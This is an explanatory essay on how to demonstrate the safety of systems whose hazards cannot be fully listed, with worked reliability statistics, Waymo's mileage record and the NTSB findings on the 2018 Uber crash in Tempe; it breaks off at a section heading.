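# Assuring the safety of systems whose failures cannot be listed in advance, from driverless cars to general-purpose AI

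## Safety assurance when hazards cannot be listed

Safety assurance means producing evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and cars have done this in much the same way for decades. Engineers list the distinct ways the system can fail, called failure modes, and then show that some measure prevents each one, catches it in time or keeps it acceptably rare. An inspector who doubts the result can dispute the list entry by entry.

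Driverless cars and general-purpose AI fit this pattern badly. General-purpose AI means AI models that people can use for many tasks the developer did not specify. Both kinds of system meet situations that nobody wrote down, and both learn much of their behaviour from data. Every system has some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safety measures are in place. In a well-understood machine, most of this risk comes from hazards on the list, but in a driverless car a good part may come from hazards nobody listed, and the size of that part is hard to estimate.

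### Listing the failures of a brake

Ordinary brakes show the method at its best. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, worked through a standard car brake for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal auto safety regulator. One of their methods was failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, which starts at the bottom. The analyst lists each function, writes down how it could fail, describes the effect and rates its severity, then looks for causes. A full FMEA goes on to the likelihood of each cause, the controls that already prevent or detect it, and the chance of detection. A cut-down version, for a car whose pedal drives one hydraulic line to the front wheels and another to the rear, might look like this:

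| Function | Failure mode | Effect on the car | Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal linkage passes on the driver's push | Breaks | No braking at any wheel | Metal fatigue | Stronger part, inspection |
| Front line carries pressure to the front wheels | Leaks | Much longer stopping distance | Corrosion | Separate rear line, warning lamp |
| Rear line carries pressure to the rear wheels | Leaks | Longer stopping distance | Corrosion | Separate front line, warning lamp |
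| Wheel-speed sensor reports a locked wheel | False report | Antilock system releases a wheel that still grips | Damaged wiring | Comparison with the other wheels |

A fault tree runs the other way, from an undesired event back to its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes how the analyst picks one such event, the "top event", and joins its causes with logical gates. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to happen. For example, the top event "the driver presses the pedal and no wheel brakes" happens if the linkage breaks OR if the front line leaks AND the rear line leaks. That gives two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event: the linkage alone, and the two lines together. A cut set with a single member means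 that one failure is enough to cause the top event, so the engineer should spend money on the linkage first.

Numbers can go on the tree as well. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the linkage breaks in one car in a million each year and that each line leaks in one car in a thousand. If the leaks are independent, the chance of losing all braking is about

10⁻⁶ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per car per year.

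The first estimate depends on the failures being independent. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that a cut set of identical parts is vulnerable to a common cause, such as a manufacturing defect that makes them all fail at once. If one leak in a hundred comes from a bad batch of hose that fails in both lines, this adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, and the total is six times the first estimate.

The list for a real brake is long. Becker and colleagues arrived at 8 safety goals for the vehicle and 198 functional safety requirements for the brake system. The Brake Report, a trade publication, estimates that a brake-by-wire system, which replaces the hydraulic link with electrical signals, could have hundreds of single failures and tens of thousands of pairs. A computer can still enumerate pairs of parts, because the parts are finite in number and each has a documented function.

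Even here, nobody claims that the list of faults is complete. Stamatelatos and colleagues state that a fault tree includes only the faults that the analyst judges realistic. The list is also manageable partly because analysts limit what it covers. Becker and colleagues stopped at the point where braking force reaches the wheels, and they assumed that any other vehicle system that requests braking does so correctly. They did not analyze whether the car should be braking at that moment, which in an ordinary car is for the driver to decide.

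### Why the list stays open for a driverless car

The engineering society SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, according to how much of the driving the car takes over. At Levels 1 and 2, the car assists with steering, speed or both, while the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but has to take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 car does all the driving under certain conditions, and a Level 5 car would do it under all conditions. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat is Level 4. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, with no human supervising. Those conditions, such as the roads, speeds and weather, make up its operating domain.

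Without a driver, the safety analysis has to cover the question that the brake engineers left outside their boundary, and it has to cover the environment too. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) describes an ADS driving past a row of parked vehicles when a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. The car is going too fast to stop. No part has failed, and the brakes would pass every line of the table above, but the developers never specified that hidden areas beside the road can contain people. Once someone has thought of this, the remedy is easy to state. The software's model of the street should represent hidden areas, and the car should drive accordingly. But developers cannot list every such case. Thirty yes-or-no features of a street scene, such as rain, a closed lane or a police officer waving traffic through, combine into more than a billion situations,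 and no amount of computing will enumerate a feature that nobody thought to include. Nolte and colleagues conclude that developers can reduce this uncertainty about an open world but can never eliminate it.

Developers reduce the hazards a driverless car may face by approving it only for certain conditions, such as mapped streets in good weather. But conditions can change during a trip, and Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the car must also respond with acceptable safety when an unforeseen event takes it outside its operating domain with little warning.

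Learned behaviour also prevents a complete list of hazards, but for a different reason. An engineer can check a brake line against a specification that says how much pressure a given force on the pedal should produce at the wheel. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, because nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is why developers train the network on examples. They can still state what they want from the whole car ("do not hit people"), but they cannot break that requirement down into smaller ones to check against the network's internal numbers. Such a model can have up to trillions of those numbers, Nolte and colleagues note, and a slight change in the input can produce a large change in the output. No single number has a function that an analyst could enter in the first column of an FMEA.

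Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that developers' assumptions about the road are now unstated and contained in the training data, so engineers have to test them with data too. They add that a team cannot validate a model once and rely on the result, because developers often fine-tune models, which means training an already trained model further for a particular task. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal numbers, so the earlier validation no longer holds.

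Nolte and colleagues object to engineers' common habit of blaming machine learning for the whole difficulty. The pedestrian case supports them, because a car running entirely on hand-written rules would hit the same person if its programmers had forgotten about hidden areas. Still, incomplete knowledge of hazards and the use of machine learning make each other worse. Anything the developers overlook about the street will also be missing from the training data, and nobody can find the omission afterwards by reading the code.

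General-purpose AI has both problems. Its behaviour is learned, and its environment is whatever people type into it and whatever files, websites and tools they connect it to. It also lacks the partial protection of an operating domain. A developer who sells one model for legal drafting, programming and medical questions has little comparable to the street map or rain limit that restricts where and when a driverless car operates.

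### The unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, and engineers who apply it assume that the car is safe as long as it does what its designers intended. ISO 21448 does not make that assumption. It addresses functional insufficiencies, which Koopman and Widen divide into incomplete requirements and technical limitations of the system. An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition, exposes it. In the parked-vehicle case, the insufficiency is the missing specification of hidden areas, and the triggering condition is a person standing in one.

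Under the standard, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether the scenario is known to them and whether it causes hazardous behaviour. (The 2019 forerunner used "safe" and "unsafe" where the 2022 edition uses "not hazardous" and "hazardous".) The examples below are illustrative.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car ahead brakes on a dry road, and tests show that the ADS stops in time | Low sun blinds a camera, and engineers have measured how often |
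| **Unknown** | A strange vehicle that nobody tested, which the ADS happens to handle well | The pedestrian between parked vehicles, before anyone had thought of it |

When engineers know about a hazardous scenario, they can redesign the sensor, keep the car off the road at sunset, or estimate how often the scenario occurs and how severe the harm would be, then decide whether to accept the risk. They can do none of this for an unknown hazardous scenario because they have not yet identified it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) identifies the explicit treatment of unknown hazardous scenarios as the standard's original contribution.

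Engineers drive, simulate and vary conditions to look for hazardous scenarios, and each one they find moves into the "known" row, where they can work on it. They also need a statistical argument that the remaining risk from scenarios they have not found is low enough, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in their summary of the standard in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. They caution that the size of each group in the grid represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk. A team could fix a thousand rare scenarios and barely reduce the danger to the public if it missed one common scenario that keeps causing injuries. The standard also calls for monitoring after release, because some hazardous scenarios will be discovered on public roads.

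### Who can act when a failure comes to light

The three public bodies that matter most in the United States have different powers. NHTSA does not approve car models before sale. It investigates suspected safety defects, oversees recalls and can order a manufacturer to carry one out. For an ADS, a recall usually means a software update. In its enforcement guidance, NHTSA (2016) took the view that software counts as motor vehicle equipment and that these powers extend to fully self-driving vehicles, even where no federal safety standard yet covers the technology. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot force a company or another agency to adopt them. In a letter to NHTSA, the NTSB drew lessons from four crashes between 2016 and 2019, three of them fatal, and listed NHTSA's own enforcement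 among the safety issues. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that companies need to test or deploy driverless cars in the state, and it can restrict, suspend or revoke them.

### Average rates and single failures

These bodies receive two kinds of evidence. One is an average rate, a count of crashes or injuries divided by exposure (for cars, usually miles driven). The other is a single failure, or a handful of similar ones, that reveals a defect. Neither kind can settle the question the other addresses, though people often argue as if it could.

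A good average crash rate can hide a defect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers on certain streets have 400 crashes in 100 million miles, and that an ADS fleet covering the same distance on the same streets has 100. Suppose also that 3 of those 100 crashes happened because the software classifies a slow horse-drawn cart as a parked object. Fixing the defect would reduce the count to 97, but chance alone typically moves a count of 100 by about ten in either direction, so nobody watching the average would notice the defect or its repair. One human driver's misjudgment of a cart doesn't make other drivers misjudge carts, but every car in the fleet runs the same software and will probably make the same mistake at the next cart. If the company expands into a farming county full of carts, the old average will be a poor guide to what happens there.

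One horrifying crash can prove that a fleet of driverless cars has a defect, but it is very weak evidence about how often they crash. The fleet may still have fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

American defect law tends to focus on particular failures rather than a system's overall effect on safety. Under NHTSA's guidance, which relies on 1970s court decisions about wheels and carburettors, the agency can find a defect from the record of failures alone, without knowing the root cause. Those failures must be more than trivial in number but need not make up a substantial percentage. Where the cause is known, a software defect exists even if nothing has yet gone wrong on the road, and if the hazard is serious enough, even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries can make the risk unreasonable. The agency may also compare a component's failure rate with those of similar components,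 or a vehicle's with those of its peers. But none of these tests takes into account the crashes that the rest of the manufacturer's system prevented. A company with the cart defect would have to fix it even though its system had avoided 300 crashes.

Unlike a defect finding, an average shows whether the public is better off with these cars than without them. But this evidence takes a long time to gather, because the rarer and more serious the failure, the more miles a fleet has to drive before its rate is meaningful.

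## How much failure-free operation proves

A fleet of driverless cars that has never killed anyone may be very safe, or it may not have driven far enough for a death to be likely. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the US rate in 2013. That year, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

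### From a clean record to an upper bound

Suppose each mile carries a probability F of a death, and the miles are independent. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. When F is tiny, this is very nearly e^(−Fn), where Fn is the expected number of deaths in n miles.

A clean record never shows that F is zero. It does make high values of F hard to believe, because a fleet with a high F would probably have had a death by now. By convention, statisticians rule out any F that would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. The boundary lies where

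e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so Fn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and F ≈ 3/n.

So after n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The same rule works if n counts flights, hours or questions put to an AI model. To get RAND's figure, turn the formula round and put in the human death rate (with 2.996 in place of 3):

n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing for more common failures takes far less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and the same fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months. The distance required also depends on the choice of 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components,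 and at that level 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

The formula also appears in the ISO 21448 standard. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain how an annex to the standard applies it to automatic emergency braking. Such a system sometimes brakes when there is no hazard, and the car behind may run into it. In the annex's example, these collisions must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions among human drivers, and the formula gives the distance that the test car must cover without a false braking. If the car brakes falsely before then, it fails the test. The team cannot keep extending the test until the car passes, because that would make a bad system much more likely to pass. If the failure is serious enough, the engineers have to change the system and start a new test from zero.

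### Showing that the cars are better

A spotless record that matches human drivers is the cheapest result to establish. Real fleets will have deaths sooner or later, and their makers usually want to claim that the cars are better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's distances for claims of that sort are much longer:

| What the fleet has to show about deaths | Miles | Years for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
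| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no deaths at all | 275 million | 12.5 |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an even chance of detecting it | 5 billion | 225 |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 518 |
| Rate 5% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 |

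The figure of 11 billion miles comes from comparing two death counts. Over that distance, there would be about 124 deaths with human drivers and about 99 with cars that are 20% safer. Chance typically moves a count of 99 by its square root, about ten, so the gap of 25 is two and a half times the usual noise. That is just wide enough for a test that passes the safer cars 80% of the time and passes cars no safer than human drivers at most 5% of the time. Over 5 billion miles, the safer cars would fail the test half the time. If the cars are only 5% safer, the gap is a quarter as wide. Because the gap grows in proportion to the distance and the noise grows with its square root, the fleet then needs at least sixteen times as many miles.

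Even these distances are too short, because Kalra and Paddock assumed for simplicity that the human death rate is known exactly. One year's deaths give an estimate of the underlying rate, which also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became better at protecting people. If a fleet takes twelve years to beat a benchmark, the human rate may have fallen below that benchmark by then.

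### Waymo's 271.3 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven almost exactly RAND's first distance. It reports 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the car or driving it remotely) through June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At the human fatality rate RAND used, 2.96 deaths would be expected over that distance, and the chance of none would be e^(−2.96), or about 5%.

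So a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles required by the 2013 death rate. But the same record would pass against the 2024 rate, which was higher, at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, and so requires only 250 million miles.

Neither result is a finding about Waymo, because the national rate covers different driving. It includes rural roads, freeways, heavy trucks and motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile as road users in general. Waymo has driven mostly on city streets in warm places. The company advises against comparing its cars with a national average and instead uses human crashes on surface streets in the counties where it operates.

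The units don't match either. RAND's rate is the number of people killed divided by the miles driven by all vehicles, while Waymo counts how many of its own vehicles were in a crash. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in a crash after 100. Crashes in US police reports involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If fatal crashes also averaged 1.8 vehicles and each killed one person, an ordinary human driver covering Waymo's distance would be involved in about five fatal crashes, not three, and a clean record would be much stronger evidence than the 5% suggests.

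It is also doubtful that the record is free of deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths. It includes them in a category called "serious injury or worse", explaining that it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful result on deaths alone. Humanoid Liability, a website about legal responsibility for robots, describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a man died after a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light. The website is a weak source, but counting even one death raises the 95% upper bound from 3/n to about 4.74/n, and the distance needed to match RAND's human rate from 275 million miles to 435 million.

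It may seem unfair to count a death that the Waymo could not have prevented. But the human benchmark includes thousands of deaths in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong, so a fair comparison has to include them for the driverless cars too. (A later death, in Dallas in August 2026, falls outside the 271.3 million miles by both date and city. According to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a car hit the man first and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.)

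A driverless car can also be involved in a crash without being touched. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo excludes such crashes from its comparison with human drivers because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it could hide harm from a car that habitually stops where other drivers don't expect it.

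Kalra and Paddock called it impossible to drive these distances before putting the cars on sale. Waymo's 271.3 million miles do not contradict this, because the cars were already running without a driver on public roads. The company gathered this evidence by exposing the public, with permission, to the risk it was measuring.

### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers had faced this problem more than twenty years before RAND did. For the flight-control software that airliners depend on, the usual target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot demonstrate such a rate. By the 3/n rule, it would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would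 still need 340 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of the program and the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two given versions fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testers can verify the first rate in a reasonable time, but the second depends on independence. The versions may share a flaw, like two brake lines made from the same bad batch of hose, and nobody can rule this out by inspection. To check for independence, testers would have to watch for joint failures, which are as rare as the event they set out to measure.

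In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how confident a clean record should make anyone about the future. They started from ignorance, which they expressed by treating all failure rates as equally likely before the test. After n hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another m hours is then

n / (n + m).

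If m equals n, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand without failing, and only about a 1% chance of running for another hundred thousand. Similarly, a taxi fleet that has driven 271.3 million miles without a death would have an even chance of driving that far again without one, and about a 1% chance of driving another 27 billion miles without one. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who wants to claim much more than this after a test must have had good reasons to believe it beforehand.

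Safety is easier to demonstrate this way for cars than for aircraft because human drivers set a less demanding standard. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours of driving, so the target is some 270 times looser than the one for airliners. A large commercial fleet could just about drive enough hours to show that it meets this target.

### Counting what engineers already know

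RAND's calculation leaves out everything known before the first mile. The developer may already have good evidence from simulation, closed-track tests and the design itself, and Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the road record. But an ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and the result can depend heavily on details of those probabilities that nobody can justify.

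Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to commit to only one or two statements, such as being 90% sure that the death rate for driverless cars is at most a tenth of the rate for human drivers. Many different sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues developed the idea for safety-critical software, and Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

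In this example the least favourable case is easy to find. It puts the whole 90% at exactly a tenth of the human rate, the worst value the statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where a bad car has the best chance of looking good for a long time. Write p for the human rate and ε for a tenth of it. The odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver start at 9 to 1, and after n miles without a death they are at least

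9 × e^((p − ε)n) to 1.

The odds reach the 19 to 1 needed for 95% confidence after about 76 million miles, little more than a quarter of RAND's distance. The shorter distance is due entirely to the earlier evidence, since an assessor who started out only 50% sure would need 300 million miles, more than RAND's figure.

A single death can undo these gains if the assessor has not ruled out a perfect car. In the least favourable case, the assessor's whole 90% confidence rested on the car being perfect, which the death has disproved. To avoid this, the assessor must also set a floor, a death rate so low that no real car could be below it. Someone must justify the 90% as well. If it rests on simulations, they will leave out anything the developers overlooked, such as a pedestrian between parked vehicles, and the 90% will be too high.

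Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of shortening a road test, including Bayesian statistics. For threats to validity, they gave Bayesian statistics the full range of ratings, from worst to best, because so much depends on how engineers use it. They say the ratings are subjective. Another approach they considered is to count a more common event that precedes the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one false braking in 100 leads to a rear-end collision. Then the acceptable rate of false braking is 100 times the acceptable rate of collisions, and the test is 100 times shorter. But engineers have to know the one-in-100 figure, and it may differ between systems. Betschinske and colleagues know of no established method for adjusting a figure taken from an earlier system, and they found no alternative that could fully replace driving on real roads.

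### When miles are not alike

The 3/n rule assumes that every mile carries the same chance of failure, regardless of what happened on earlier miles. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this requires that failures be independent of one another, that their expected number grow in proportion to the distance, and that two practically never happen at once.

Miles driven by cars that share software and a city are not always independent evidence of safety. Suppose a power cut darkens every traffic light in a city one evening a year. A fleet could drive 50 million miles there in a year and meet that situation only once. If the software handles dark traffic lights badly, hundreds of cars will fail within the same hour, after months of failure-free miles that seemed to show they were safe. For hazards like this, the strength of the evidence depends more on how many times the fleet has met the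 hazard than on how many miles it has driven.

The miles also have to resemble future driving. Waymo notes that none of the cities in its data gets appreciable snow, so its 271.3 million miles contain almost no evidence about driving in snow. A company can correct for differences it has noticed, for example by comparing its cars with human drivers in the same districts, but it cannot correct for a condition that is missing from its data.

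Random sampling does not solve this. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) reports a small experiment comparing ways to choose 200 of 1,000 images from a car's front camera to test a pedestrian detector. Only two of the 1,000 showed night or low light, and the random selection contained neither, as will happen about 64% of the time. A second selection deliberately favoured risky scenes. The detector missed a pedestrian in risky conditions in 98.5% of those images, against 34% of the random ones. This selection could still include only the two night or low-light images that existed. Targeted searching therefore finds failures faster, but such a test can't measure the failure rate on the road, because the engineers chose the images for being difficult.

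### Miles driven on earlier software

Waymo changed its software and hardware many times over its 271.3 million miles, and under a strict reading of the test in ISO 21448, a changed system needs a new test. For death rates this is hopeless, because each version would be replaced long before it had driven enough miles to establish a usefully low upper bound. In an invented example, a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week and receives new software every four weeks covers 20 million miles with each version. Even with no deaths in that distance, the upper bound would be 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

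Waymo pools the miles driven by all versions of its system. It says that dividing them by version would weaken the statistics, that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown, and that earlier research on features such as automatic emergency braking pooled different manufacturers' systems. These are fair reasons for pooling when estimating how Waymo's cars have affected road safety so far. Whether the version released last week is safe is a separate question. To answer it, Waymo evaluates each new release against its own acceptance criteria instead of relying on the pooled record.

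Miles driven on an old version can still count as evidence for a new one if there is reason to think the new version is no worse. Suppose a fleet drove 275 million miles without a death on one version, which gives 95% confidence that this version is at least as safe as human drivers. Suppose also that tests give 99% confidence that an update did not make the cars more dangerous. The chance that either conclusion is wrong is at most 6%, so confidence in the updated cars is at least 94%. After ten such updates, the guaranteed minimum falls to 85%, and after 95 it falls to zero, unless new miles have replaced the old ones.

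How believable the 99% is depends on the kind of change. When a programmer corrects one hand-written rule, colleagues can often trace which situations the correction affects. Retraining a neural network may change its behaviour in any situation, including rare ones that the old version met only a few times and handled correctly. Regression tests, which run the new version through situations that the old one handled well, will catch a new fault only if someone kept an example that exposes it. But developers mostly change software to remove faults, so the current version may well be better than the pooled record suggests, and nobody can tell from the old miles which effect is larger.

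### Failures of a type nobody has seen

So far every failure has counted the same. Engineers also want to know how many of the failures still to come will be of types they have never met, because those are the ones they have had no chance to fix. The mathematician I. J. Good published an answer in 1953, building on work that Alan Turing had done during the war. The chance that the next failure is of a new type is approximately

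(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of failures seen).

The failures that would have been a surprise, given all the others in the record, are those whose type appears only once. Their share of all recorded failures is therefore a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next failure will be a surprise.

Suppose a fleet has 50 failures in 10 million miles, all of them minor. Six recurring types account for 38 of the failures, and 12 other types have appeared once each. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 12/50, or about one in four. The fleet has 5 failures per million miles, so even if engineers fixed all 18 known types perfectly, it would still have about 1.2 failures per million miles from types not yet seen.

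The estimate depends on how the analyst groups failures into types. Failures involving a horse-drawn cart, a parade float and a street sweeper could count as one type seen three times, "unusual vehicle", or as three types seen once each. The sensible test is whether one repair would fix them all, which is not always clear before the repair. The estimate also does not predict how severe new failures will be. Because it is calculated from observed failures, it cannot be used for deaths in a fleet that has had none, and analysts have to apply it to more common events such as minor collisions or sudden braking.

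Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) why unseen types of failure can matter more than the seen ones. In an example that again uses invented numbers, two fleets both have 10 failures per million miles. The first has 10 types of failure, each occurring once per million miles. The second has 10,000 types, each occurring once per billion miles. After 10 million miles, both fleets have had about 100 failures, so their average rates look the same. In the first fleet, each type has occurred about ten times, and once the engineers fix every type, the cars stop failing. In the second, nearly all of the 100 failures are of different types, so fixing every one removes about 1% of the types and lowers the rate from 10 per million miles to 9.9.

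The second fleet would have to drive about 690 million miles, with a perfect repair after every failure, to halve its failure rate. Repairs worked well on common failures, but each remaining type of failure is so rare that fixing it barely lowers the total rate, which stays high because of all the rare types combined.

Koopman's argument assumes that each rare type of failure needs its own repair, which may be too pessimistic. A car that slows down whenever its sensors disagree could cope with thousands of strange situations, and a network trained on more examples may improve even on scenes it wasn't trained on. A developer can partly measure how much this helps by tracking the share of failures that are of types seen only once. After 10 million miles, that share is almost zero in the first fleet and about 99% in the second. If it stays high in a real fleet as the miles accumulate, the repairs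 are not preventing the rare types of failure.

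## The fatal Uber test crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB investigated for 20 months and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

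Uber could have learned very little about this danger from its mileage. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if every run was a full loop. Even with no deaths in those miles, the 3/n rule could not have ruled out a death rate nearly 500 times the human one. An operator was also supervising, so the miles tested the car and the operator together. Uber had no warning from earlier crashes either. Its test fleet had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode from September 2016 onwards. Other vehicles ran into the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car did not hit a pedestrian in any.

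### The last six seconds

The car's sensors were working. Its radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The automated driving system tracked her until the car hit her but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
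| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

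(The car lost a little speed towards the end because it was approaching a planned right turn.)

The ADS predicted an object's path from a goal typical of its class and from its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already located it. The typical goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along that lane, so the software treated that as its probable path. Two positions half a second apart are enough to show that something is moving sideways across a road, but whenever the classification changed, the software dropped the history and treated Herzberg as a new object. When it classified her as unknown, she had no goal, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to predict a path, that path usually ran alongside the car in the next lane.

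At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked. The software now detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², or to increase its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then delayed braking for one second, a feature called action suppression that Uber's engineers had added because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, though the car gave her no alert. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would slow gently to reduce the severity of the crash and sound an alert. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at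 39 mph.

Removing the delay would have helped little by itself. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. More time was lost in the preceding four seconds, when the ADS had detected her but mispredicted her path.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but Uber disabled it whenever the ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed ideal sensors, and the system's stated speed range for pedestrians ended at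 43 mph, just below the car's speed. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scene at the correct speed with a dummy on a closed course. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### A hazard that Uber taught its operators about

The NTSB found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The ADS did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's movements if it had tracked them continuously as a pedestrian, but in Tempe it kept discarding the tracking history this required.

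Jaywalking was an easy hazard to list in advance. Uber's training course prepared operators for jaywalkers and used motorized dummies to imitate pedestrians. Operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers during test drives (the NTSB says "routinely" in one passage and "occasionally" in another). The median had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path, and the city had put up four signs beside it telling people not to cross there. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, noted that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections, away from crosswalks. He called the sequence of events "predictable except for the exact time and place".

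This was a known hazard, unlike the pedestrian between parked vehicles. Uber's trainers had listed it, but the software's designers either had not or had left the operator to handle it.

It was harder to foresee the exact combination of a woman on foot whose bicycle may have confused the classifier, a classification that kept changing, and a rule that discarded the record of her movements each time it changed. But an engineer could have found the weakness in that rule without thinking of jaywalkers, by asking what happens to a prediction when the classification changes. That is an ordinary FMEA question about a deliberately written function. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history through such changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact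 and braked in time. This is weak evidence about how the software would handle jaywalkers in general, because Uber ran the test itself and used the scene that had prompted the repair.

### The operator as the last safeguard

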